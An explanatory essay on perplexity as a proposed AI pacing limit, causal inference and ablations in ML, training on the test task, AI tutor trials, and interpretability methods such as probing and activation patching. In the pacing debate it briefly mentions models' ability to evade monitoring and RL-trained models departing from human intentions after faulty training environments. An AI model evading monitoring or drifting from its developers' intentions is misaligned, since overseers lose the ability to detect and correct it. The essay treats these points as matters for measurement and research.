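*Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. For a text of N tokens, where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next,

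perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

If a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, its perplexity is 4, which means it did as well on average as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. The logarithm of perplexity is the average pretraining loss, so lowering one lowers the other.

OpenAI measured its models on its own source code, which outsiders presumably had not trained on. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain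 (2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast.

Loss has no ceiling at 100% where models' scores would bunch together, and Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that it has held up well while many benchmarks became obsolete. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's own loss curve on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but he objects to using it as the basis for a limit.

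His first objection is that the loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later training stage where models learn to solve problems and write code. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on his reply, gives his figures for OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a general index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

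Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that in OpenAI's own data the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models. Pachocki had himself acknowledged that perplexity leaves out these gains. According to overfeed.news, he also states that letting a model reason step by step doesn't reduce its perplexity.

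Kaplan's second objection is that a company could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero could be extremely capable, but its perplexity on any text containing a Z would be infinite. A milder version would be harder to spot. If one token in a hundred contains some rare feature, and the company divides the model's probability for those tokens by 500 million, the average loss rises by 0.20. A model with a loss of 0.76 would then score 0.96 and appear weaker than GPT-4.

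A limit on how low a model's loss may be gives companies a reason to make a capable model show a high loss. They had no reason to do this before, because they wanted a low loss, which was hard to fake. This is adversarial Goodhart. Past evidence that loss tracks capability is of little use in predicting whether it would still do so under a limit, because all of that evidence comes from companies that were trying to reduce the loss.

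Even honest companies would have trouble comparing their numbers. *Perplexity of a probability distribution*, a researcher's notes, warns that changing the vocabulary of tokens changes the perplexity. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If one divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their average losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove the difference. Mowshowitz mentions concerns that OpenAI's graph may not correct for a change of vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the recent acceleration may be an artefact of the measurement. He doubts that the acceleration is an artefact but considers it possible, since OpenAI admits that it has little test data.

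There is also a mathematical reason not to rely on perplexity to choose between models. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, presented at ICML 2026, proves that if a certain type of language model predicts some text accurately and confidently, there is other text on which its perplexity is very low but its prediction is wrong. The proof does not establish how often this happens.

Kaplan's remaining objection is that companies that can't improve pretraining under the limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of models departing from human intentions. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of environments for such training and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. The limit might therefore hold down the measured quantity while increasing the danger it was supposed to reduce.

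Larsen and colleagues share several of these doubts and add that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force, and could catch up very quickly once it was lifted or broken. They also find it plausible that existing pretrained models are good enough for later training to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They still favour the proposal because slower progress in pretraining would allow more time, auditors could inspect the training code and data, and once companies had adopted a standard, it could be improved when someone exploited it. They think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set.

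The two sides disagree less than the exchange suggests. Pachocki proposed using perplexity alongside other measurements, and Kaplan wants to keep it and add three: capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4.5 with o3 is decisive against limiting loss alone, because capability rose with no improvement in loss. Such a limit might still have some effect, since o3 might have been even stronger with better pretraining.

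## Finding the cause of a difference in performance

Measuring two models shows how far apart they are, but explaining the gap usually takes an experiment. For example, Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4.5 with o3 doesn't show how much of o3's 12-point lead in capability came from reinforcement learning, because the two models also differed in their pretraining.

### Effects and confounders

An *intervention* is a deliberate change to one factor while everything else stays the same. Its causal effect on a system is

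effect = Y(1) − Y(0)

where Y(1) is the outcome with the intervention and Y(0) is the outcome the same system would have had without it. A student who takes a course with an AI tutor can't also take it for the first time without one, so nobody ever sees both outcomes for one student. Machine learning researchers are better off, since they can train a network twice, with and without some change.

People who compare existing models lose this advantage. Suppose models with a new type of layer average 72% on a benchmark and models without it average 64%. Well-funded companies adopted the layer first, and they also had cleaner training data, so their models would have averaged 70% even without it. Then

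observed difference = effect of the layer + difference that would have existed anyway

8 points = 2 points + 6 points

Funding is a confounder here because it led companies to adopt the layer and also let them buy better data, which raised their scores. A researcher who knows each company's budget can compare companies with similar budgets. But this works only for confounders that someone has thought of and measured.

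Randomisation also deals with confounders nobody has thought of. If a coin toss decides which models get the layer, then funding and everything else settled before the toss will on average be the same in both groups. The 6 points disappear on average, and the difference between the groups estimates the layer's effect. Chance can still leave the groups unequal in a particular experiment, especially a small one. An experiment on a tutor also needs a control group, because students learn from ordinary lessons, and only a comparison with similar students over the same period can separate that learning from the tutor's effect.

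A randomised experiment and a leaderboard may use the same test, but the causal conclusion depends on how the researchers decided which models or students would get the intervention.

### An ablation step by step

Machine learning researchers usually attribute a gain by *ablation*, which means removing one component of a system, retraining it and checking how far the score falls. Take an image classifier with a new type of layer and a new training schedule. To find the effect of the layer, a careful researcher would proceed as follows:

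1. Replace the new layer with an ordinary one that has the same number of parameters. Simply deleting it would make the network smaller, and the score might fall for that reason.
2. Choose the learning rate and similar settings afresh for the altered version, trying as many options as for the full system. The old settings may suit only the full system.
3. Train both versions several times with different *seeds*, the numbers that determine the random starting point and other random choices.
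4. Score every run on the same test set and compare the averages.

The results might look like this:

| Version | Accuracy in five runs (%) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| With the new layer | 81.2, 80.1, 81.9, 80.6, 81.2 | 81.0 |
| Without it | 80.3, 79.6, 81.1, 79.9, 80.6 | 80.3 |

The difference is 0.7 points, with a standard error of 0.4. With so few runs, the 95% range extends about 2.3 standard errors either way, from −0.2 to 1.6 points, so the layer may have no effect. A researcher who trained each version once could have found anything from a loss of 1.0 point to a gain of 2.3. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.7 points, a researcher would need about 13 runs of each version by Miller's planning formula, which few people can afford for a large language model.

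This design requires retraining the network without the layer. Switching the layer off in a trained network, as researchers do when they study a model's internals, shows how much that network relies on the layer. Performance may drop by far more than the layer had improved it, because a network trained without the layer would have learned to compensate.

Removing components one at a time can also mislead. Suppose that removing the new schedule instead lowers the score from 81.0% to 80.4%, and that removing both the layer and the schedule lowers it to 76.5%. Each looks nearly worthless when removed alone, yet together they add 4.5 points, because either one achieves most of the gain by itself. The researcher would discover this only by training all four combinations, and ten components would have 1,024 combinations.

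### Gains credited to the wrong change

Lipton and Steinhardt, in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, complain that researchers too often propose several changes at once without proper ablations. Sometimes only one of the changes causes the improvement, but readers conclude that all of them are necessary. Lipton and Steinhardt suspect that reviewers' preference for technical novelty encourages this, since a paper about a complex new model looks more original than one about careful tuning.

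Their main example is a 2018 study of language models, in which Melis, Dyer and Blunsom re-examined published improvements that researchers had credited to elaborate new architectures. The gains had come from better choices of *hyperparameters*, the settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate. When the three researchers tuned all the architectures equally, the best was a standard LSTM, a type of network that had hardly changed since 1997.

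Unequal tuning can make one of two equally good methods appear better. If a method's accuracy is normally distributed across settings with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the best of five settings will on average be 1.16 points above the mean, and the best of 50 will be 2.25 points above it. Someone who tries 50 settings for a new method and five for an equally good old one should therefore expect the new method to score about 1.1 points higher.

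This also happened outside language modelling. *Are We Learning Yet?*, a 2021 review by Liao, Taori and colleagues of 107 survey papers from many parts of machine learning, found the same failures repeatedly. In deep metric learning, where networks learn to judge how similar two inputs are, several teams repeated earlier comparisons with the same underlying network and the same amount of tuning for each method, and the best methods hardly differed. Most of the apparent progress had come from stronger networks and more tuning in newer papers. Details of the code also affect results. On a simulated running task, one implementation of a reinforcement learning algorithm earned an average reward of nearly 2,000, while another earned 500.

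A paper can also identify the right change and give the wrong reason for it. In 2015, Ioffe and Szegedy introduced batch normalization, which rescales the numbers inside a network during training, and explained its benefits by a reduction in "internal covariate shift". According to Lipton and Steinhardt, the paper never defined this term precisely enough to test the explanation, and some later work suggests that the explanation is wrong. Others repeated it as fact anyway. An ablation can confirm that batch normalization helps, but testing the explanation would require an experiment that changes the supposed shift. Steinhardt admits to a similar fault. He wrote in a 2017 paper that data with many dimensions gave attackers more room to construct attacks, but he ran no experiment that varied the number of dimensions.

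Lipton and Steinhardt call ablations neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method, and note that researchers can also learn by other means. For instance, Chen, Bolton and Manning examined a reading comprehension benchmark in 2016 and found that 73% of the questions could be answered from a single sentence and only 2% required several. Simpler networks and linear classifiers then outperformed the complicated architectures that others had tried on it.

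### Training on the test task

Researchers who compare language models face the same problem on a larger scale, because the models differ in training data that outsiders usually can't see. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) examines how scores are affected by *training on the test task*, which means using any knowledge of a benchmark's task during training. The term doesn't cover training on the test questions themselves, which researchers regard as cheating. Qwen's developers, for example, added instructions like those users write to their pretraining data, and Llama 3's developers chose their data mixture partly by testing its effect on benchmark scores. Both practices are legitimate, but they can distort rankings of language models by preparing some models better than others for the benchmark's task.

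The study covered 56 base models, which have been through pretraining but not the later training that turns them into assistants. They ranged from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. The main benchmarks were MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, the set of grade-school mathematics problems. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023, since developers began to report such practices at about that time, and fitted the formula

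accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N + r

Here C is the computation used in pretraining, c is the value of log C at which accuracy starts to rise above chance, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal computation. This lead was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

Researchers could not remove task training from finished models, and retraining all of them without it would have been far too expensive. To test whether it caused this lead, they instead gave every model extra task training. Each model trained on about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks for MMLU, and on about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead then almost disappeared. Older models gained much more from the extra training than newer ones, as one would expect if the newer ones had already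 had plenty of it.

This comparison is observational, since the researchers did not control the models' ages. They therefore added an experiment with only older models. They gave one copy of each model the task training and left another copy unchanged as a control. Nothing else differed between the two groups, so the training must have caused any gap between them.

| Groups compared | Gap on MMLU (points) | Gap on GSM8K (points) |
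|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models, as released | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| Newer and older models, after equal task training | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models with and without task training | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same two groups, after further task training for both | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The experiment reproduced a gap of roughly the right size and then removed it. This shows that task training can cause such a gap and that the adjustment removes a gap caused this way, but it doesn't prove what was in the newer models' training data.

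A different explanation would be that the newer models had been trained on the test questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested this by changing the format of two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag. These benchmarks usually don't list the options in the prompt, and the model's answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. In that format, newer and older models did about equally well. When the questions were made multiple-choice, like MMLU's, the newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. Making the reverse change to MMLU, so that the prompt no longer listed the options, reduced their lead from 6.8 points to 0.8. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats, so the newer models probably scored higher on MMLU because they were better at multiple-choice questions, not because they had more knowledge.

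The adjustment also changed the ranking of model families. As released, Qwen 1.5 was clearly ahead of Llama 2, and the Pythia models did no better than chance at any size. After equal task training, all three families performed about the same for a given amount of computation.

Task training also changed how ability appeared to emerge with scale. Without it, older models began to beat chance on MMLU at about 1.3 × 10²² training operations, roughly the scale of Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model. After task training on 64,000 examples, they began to beat chance at about 5.6 × 10²⁰, less than a twentieth as much computation. A linear fit of accuracy to the logarithm of computation explained 63% of the variation between models before task training and 95% after it. Replacing accuracy with a continuous metric, as Schaeffer and colleagues recommended, had not removed the jump on MMLU. Part of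 the apparent sudden gain in knowledge therefore came from models becoming able to handle the test's format.

Models with more pretraining still scored much higher after the extra training, so it did not erase all the real differences between models along with the unfair ones. But whether a particular difference is unfair depends on the question. A lead of 7.3 points is real, whatever its cause, for someone who will use a base model exactly as released. A researcher who wants to know whether newer pretraining methods get more out of the same computation has to remove the effect of task training, because it is a confounder.

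The result is consistent with developers still making progress. Many newer models are smaller and trained on more data, which makes them cheaper to run. For example, Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter model closely matches the performance of Llama 2's 70-billion-parameter model, and the two used similar amounts of pretraining computation. The 56 base models are also several generations old, so results from them are weak evidence about what has caused progress since then.

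Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues doubt that anyone could detect or forbid the practice effectively. They compare it to training at altitude, which gave some runners an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers let everyone do it, and athletes came to regard it as a good way to train.

### How faulty measurement distorts an effect

Even perfect randomisation can't correct a bad measure of the outcome. *Testing Causal Theories with Learned Proxies* (Knox, Lucas and Cho, 2022), a guide for political scientists, distinguishes random noise in a proxy from contamination by another factor, and the two have quite different consequences for causal claims.

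In the table, a researcher tests whether a new training method makes a model's answers more accurate, and an automatic grader marks the answers. The method improves accuracy in the first case and has no effect in the second.

| | Without the method | With the method | Apparent effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: true accuracy | 60% | 70% | +10 |
| Case 1: grader misjudges a random 10% of answers | 58% | 66% | +8 |
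| Case 2: true accuracy | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Case 2: grader accepts 5% of wrong answers without the method and 20% with it | 62% | 68% | +6 |

Random grading mistakes make a difference in performance look smaller. If the grader misjudges a share e of all answers, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by 1 − 2e, which is 0.8 when e is 0.1. The direction of the difference is still correct as long as the grader is right more often than not.

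In the second case, the grader's error depends on the treatment. This could happen if the method made answers longer and more confident, so that the grader let more mistakes through. The error then creates an apparent effect where there is none, and it can reverse a real one. For example, a method that lowered true accuracy to 57% would still appear to raise it by 3.6 points. Collecting more answers can make the result more misleading, because the error bars shrink around the wrong number. The researcher needs to check a sample of the grader's decisions by hand, separately for each version of the model.

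When test scores are on a continuous scale, random noise leaves the average difference in points unchanged. But education researchers usually divide that difference by the standard deviation of students' scores, which noise increases. If a lesson raises scores by 3 points and students' true scores have a standard deviation of 10, the effect is 0.30 standard deviations. If the test adds noise with a standard deviation of 7.5, the standard deviation of the measured scores rises to 12.5 and the effect falls to 0.24.

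Errors in measuring a confounder also bias comparisons. Suppose accuracy rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in computation, and newer models use about three times as much computation as older ones, which is half of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. Newer models will then score 5 points higher from computation alone. If noise makes up 20% of the variation in the computation estimates within each generation, the slope estimated by regression will be 8 points instead of 10. Adjusting for computation will then remove only 4 of the 5 points, leaving a false one-point advantage for newer models.

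Knox and colleagues nevertheless conclude that, although researchers using imperfect proxies generally can't recover the exact size of an effect, in many common situations they can establish that it exists and whether it is positive or negative. To do so, they have to state what might be contaminating the proxy, and the conclusion may fail if the treatment directly affects the marking, as in the second case.

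### Three trials of AI tutors

Measuring the effects of AI on people raises all these problems. Three randomised trials of AI tutors reported in 2026 appear to contradict one another. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google and Fab AI, 2026) reports a gain of 0.26 standard deviations in mathematics in Sierra Leone. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports gains of 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year in Tennessee. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports that grades fell by 0.37 standard deviations among sections of the same course at the University of Maryland.

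| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,763 students in 48 classrooms | Students in remedial mathematics at 18 middle schools | 2,379 undergraduates with 30 instructors |
| Treatment | Lessons in which pairs of students worked with Gemini | Practice on Khan Academy, with its AI tutor one click away | A chatbot on the course website |
| Comparison | Ordinary lessons | Ordinary remedial sessions, often with other software | Ordinary courses |
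| Use | About 15 hours in eight weeks | 30 minutes of practice a week, with few messages to the tutor | About 15% of students tried it |
| Outcome | Mathematics test by an outside body | The district's regular mathematics test | Final course grade |

In Sierra Leone, the researchers randomly chose half the classrooms in each school and grade to use Gemini. Teachers in both groups had the same training, so better training can't explain the gain. Oxford MeasurEd, an outside organisation, wrote, ran and scored the tests without knowing which students had used Gemini, which makes errors that depend on the treatment much less likely. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from 0.03 to 0.49. Some students also missed a test, and the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their trials, lists 1,637 students at the final test and 1,423 in the balanced panel.

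The figure of 0.26 is an *intention-to-treat* effect. It compares everyone assigned to the Gemini classrooms with everyone assigned to the others, however much they used Gemini, and so preserves the benefit of randomisation. Google and Fab AI also estimate that 12 hours of use would raise scores by 0.38. This is close to the overall effect divided by the share of students who reached 12 hours (69%), a calculation that is correct only if students who did less gained nothing. They separately estimate a gain of 0.016 per hour, or about 0.19 for 12 hours, so 0.38 is probably too high if the benefit builds up gradually.

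The trial also does not isolate the effect of the AI, because the lessons involved computers or tablets, work in pairs, prepared questions and a closing class discussion, and no group had all of these without Gemini. Google and Fab AI acknowledge this, describing the treatment as an integrated approach in which the teachers' contribution was essential.

The Tennessee trial has a similar limitation. Some of its control group also used technology, since 14 of the 18 schools used some practice software in ordinary remedial sessions. Oreopoulos and Low estimate a gain of 0.0072 standard deviations per hour of practice. Other researchers had estimated between 0.0047 and 0.0086 for Khan Academy without an AI tutor, so the practice alone could explain the result. Nearly all students tried the tutor, but the typical student wrote to it in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.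 Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

Oreopoulos and Low also had to keep the groups comparable after randomisation. Students leave remedial sessions once they catch up, so if the programme works, the students it helps most leave first. Analysing only those who remain would then compare the programme's least successful students with the whole range of controls. Oreopoulos and Low therefore kept every student in the analysis, including those who had left the sessions. When they dropped the students who had left, the remaining treated students' earlier scores were significantly lower than the controls', by 0.088 standard deviations.

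Their results also show how much an effect size depends on the standard deviation used to calculate it. The second-year gain was 0.084 when they divided by the standard deviation for all students at the schools, and 0.116 when they used that of the control students, whose scores varied less. The figures from Sierra Leone and Maryland are based on still other populations.

The Maryland result is the hardest to explain. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of students with access ever used the chatbot, and about 40% of those had a single session. Only two instructors ended the term with it set to guide students towards an answer instead of giving one. The estimated loss across all courses was 0.29 standard deviations, which was not significant at the 5% level. If the whole loss came from using the chatbot, users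 would have lost an average of about 1.9 standard deviations (0.29 / 0.15), which is hard to believe of a tool that many of them opened once.

So if the loss is real, most of it must have another cause, as Bartanen argues. Perhaps the instructors taught differently, or students took the chatbot as encouragement to use other AI tools. The loss could also be due to chance, because the trial randomised instructors, not students. If average grades in comparable sections vary between instructors with a standard deviation of 0.4, a comparison of ten instructors with ten others has a standard error of about 0.18, however many students each teaches.

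The outcome measure is also weaker than in the other two trials. Instructors normally set final grades themselves, and these instructors knew whether their sections had the chatbot, which could have affected their marking. Liu and colleagues also found that recorded participation on the course website fell by 0.90 standard deviations. Few students used the chatbot, and the participation measure included quizzes and assignments, so a harmless switch from looking up deadlines to asking the chatbot about them can't explain much of the drop.

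*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports better learning in a three-semester trial of 7,200 students, in which instructors designed AI tools for their own classes. Engagement did not change. Given this result, it would be wrong to conclude from the three figures that AI tutors help schoolchildren and harm undergraduates. How a course uses AI may matter more than the level of education, though this trial too compares whole packages.

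The conclusion can also depend on when researchers measure the outcome. Oreopoulos and Low describe a 2025 experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave only tutoring-style guidance avoided this harm. Researchers who measured only practice performance would have concluded that unrestricted access improved learning.

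Separating the AI's contribution from that of the rest of the lesson requires something like an ablation. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) studied AI help and *mastery* practice, in which students continue until they have answered several questions correctly in a row. Mastery practice alone helped more students reach three correct answers in a row but did not improve results on a delayed test. Combining it with AI help produced the most promising delayed results, but these were only marginally significant and mostly concerned material the students had practised.

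## Testing what happens inside a model

An ablation can show that a component improves a model's score without showing what the component does. To find that out, researchers have to look inside the model, because two systems can give identical answers using different computations.

XOR is a function of two inputs that equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. One network might compute it as "x or y, but not both", and another as "x without y, or y without x". Both give the same output for all four possible input pairs, so testing their behaviour cannot distinguish them. But the first network has an intermediate quantity for "x or y", which equals 1 for three of the four pairs, while each intermediate quantity in the second equals 1 for only one pair.

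A language model can receive far more inputs than anyone could test. Knowing whether it recalls answers or works them out by a general method may help to predict what it will do with the untested ones. The difference hardly matters for a system with only four possible inputs, because we can test them all.

Researchers who study the inside of a network mostly measure its *activations*, the numbers its units produce for a given input. Activations change with every input, unlike the network's parameters, which stay fixed after training.

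### Reading information with a probe

A *probe* is a small model that predicts some property of the input from a network's activations. To find out whether a language model's activations contain information about parts of speech, a researcher would proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on sentences whose words people have labelled as nouns, verbs and so on, and record the list of activations, h, that one layer produces for each word.
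2. Leave the model unchanged and train a *linear* probe on these lists. It computes softmax(A·h + b), where A and b are the probe's own parameters and softmax turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1.
3. Measure the probe's accuracy on new sentences.

A linear probe's high accuracy shows that a weighted sum of the activations can recover the property, but not that the model uses this information. Suppose a network classifies film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, and that activation h₁ reflects praise while h₂ reflects the review's length. If the output is 3·h₁ + 0·h₂, a probe can recover the length perfectly from h₂, but changing h₂ never changes the output.

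A probe's failure is also ambiguous, because the activations may contain information that the probe can't extract. If the activations are the two binary inputs x and y, they determine XOR, but a linear probe for XOR gets at most three of the four cases right. A probe with a hidden layer can get all four right, but only because the probe computes XOR.

The philosophy paper *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives three conditions for saying that an internal state represents a property. The state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the state to misrepresent the property. A probe tests only whether the state carries the information.

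### Did the probe do the work?

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to check for probes that learn the task themselves. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "cat", for example, always had tag 17, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags. A probe can succeed at this only by memorising which tag goes with which word. They called the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real tags and on the random tags its *selectivity*.

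The table shows their results for ELMo, a language model of the time, with 45 possible tags.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes were almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units learned meaningless tags nearly as well, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. The control also changed how ELMo's first and second layers compared. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because individual words are easier to identify from the first.

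Later work questioned the control task itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the task is unlike real language because it gives "love" only one tag, though the word can be a noun or a verb in English. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that other evidence suggested was highly selective, and the probe still got 74.48% of the random tags right. The paper therefore questions whether accuracy on random tags comes entirely from the probe. The activations identify the word, and the word determines the tag.

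Researchers still use controls designed around the specific shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying an internal state into another run would succeed. Copying succeeded more often with states from early in a chain of reasoning, so a probe could have scored well by using only a state's position. To check for this, the study shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes in its main analysis did better than their controls.

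### Explanations that ignore the model

The same worry applies to *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier. The simplest kind uses the gradient of the classifier's score with respect to each pixel. People often judged these maps by whether they looked sensible.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran two randomisation tests. One replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, starting with the output layer. The other trained a network on shuffled labels, so it memorised its training images but could only guess on new ones. A saliency map that explains what a network has learned should change in both cases.

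Plain gradients and a method called GradCAM passed, while Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps hardly changed even when every layer was random. These maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using any trained model. Two other methods, including Integrated Gradients, kept the visible outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had become random, although the pattern of positive and negative values had changed completely. Someone judging by eye could have mistaken such a map for a real explanation.

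If a saliency map looks the same for a trained and an untrained network, its likelihood ratio between them is 1, so it provides no evidence about what the network learned. A method that fails this test on one kind of image may still pass on another. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) built images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided BackProp also passed on these. Passing is only weak evidence that a method is accurate, since a map can depend on the model and still highlight the wrong pixels.

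### Copying one internal state into another run

To test whether a model uses some information, researchers have to intervene on it. The usual technique is *activation patching*. Consider two unfinished sentences:

- Anna and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a coin to
- Anna and Ben went to the shop. Anna gave a coin to

The model should continue with "Anna" when Ben is the giver and "Ben" when Anna is. Researchers call this task *indirect object identification*. A miniature network for it might have an input x, which is 1 if Ben is the giver and 0 if Anna is, and two internal units:

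a = x

b = max(0, x − a)

The output is a + b, where 1 means "Anna" and 0 means "Ben". The researcher runs the sentence with Ben as giver and saves the activations, then runs it with Anna as giver and notes the output. The researcher then runs the Anna sentence again, but replaces a with the value saved from the Ben run and lets the rest of the network run as usual.

| Run | a | b | Output | Answer |
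|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben gives | 1 | 0 | 1 | Anna |
| Anna gives | 0 | 0 | 0 | Ben |
| Anna gives, a copied from Ben's run | 1 | 0 | 1 | Anna |
| Ben gives, a copied from Anna's run | 0 | 1 | 1 | Anna |
| Ben gives, a and b copied from Anna's run | 0 | 0 | 0 | Ben |

Copying *a* into Anna's sentence reverses the answer. The researcher can conclude that *a* has a causal effect on the output in this sentence, which no probe could have shown. But *a* might represent either that the giver is Ben or that the giver is the person named second. Both sentences name Anna first, so the researcher would have to test sentences that begin "Ben and Anna" to distinguish these interpretations.

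### Backup pathways

In the fourth row, the researcher removes the signal from a and the output stays the same, because b takes over. This doesn't show that a is irrelevant, since a alone produced the output in the ordinary run. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two directions of the experiment. Restoring a state in a run that lacks the signal tests whether the state is sufficient, and removing it from a run that has the signal tests whether it is necessary.

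Real models have backups too. Researchers found parts of GPT-2 that stay mostly inactive until someone disables the parts that normally do the job. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed connections from the same model and measured how often it preferred the right name. It was still right at least 99.8% of the time with any one of three particular connections removed, but only about 31% of the time with any two removed. Testing the connections one by one would have made all three look unimportant.

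### Unnatural internal states

Unit b is never active on an ordinary sentence, only after an intervention. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that a similar effect can produce false confirmation. In their example, a network has four activations and answers "A" if any of three later units is active. One of those units computes

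max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

Inputs of class A produce the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and inputs of class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). A later unit in the network is zero for all four. A researcher subtracts the average B activations from the average A activations, which gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adds the result to the first kind of B input. The activations become (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network answers "A". But this answer comes entirely from the unit that is zero on natural inputs, so the experiment hasn't shown how the network normally recognises class A. For the other kind of B input, the same change produces "A" through a unit that real A inputs also use. Because the answer is "A" both times, the researcher can't distinguish the two cases from the output alone.

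Grant and colleagues found that three common intervention methods push activations measurably away from their natural range. These changes are not always harmful, because they may not affect what later layers compute, and whether a change matters depends on what the researcher wants to claim. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how unnatural the altered activations are and repeating the intervention in other contexts. They also kept the altered activations closer to natural ones without losing accuracy, but they warn that this only reduces the risk of activating hidden pathways.

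### How many explanations fit one small network?

Even careful experiments may not single out one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, then looked for *circuits*, which are parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour by themselves. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. Each could be read as a sequence of logic gates in about 536 ways on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They then took two candidate algorithms and searched for places where the network might implement each one. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

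Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when a network had to learn several functions at once, presumably because it had less spare capacity. Choosing the simplest explanation also failed to narrow the interpretations to one.

These totals overstate how many different algorithms fit, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm as two incompatible explanations when it appears in two places. The networks are also tiny. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should explain why.

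Chen and colleagues found two circuits in GPT-2 that were both 100% accurate on the indirect object task. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. The researchers conclude that a model can have many separate mechanisms for one task, all present in normal operation.

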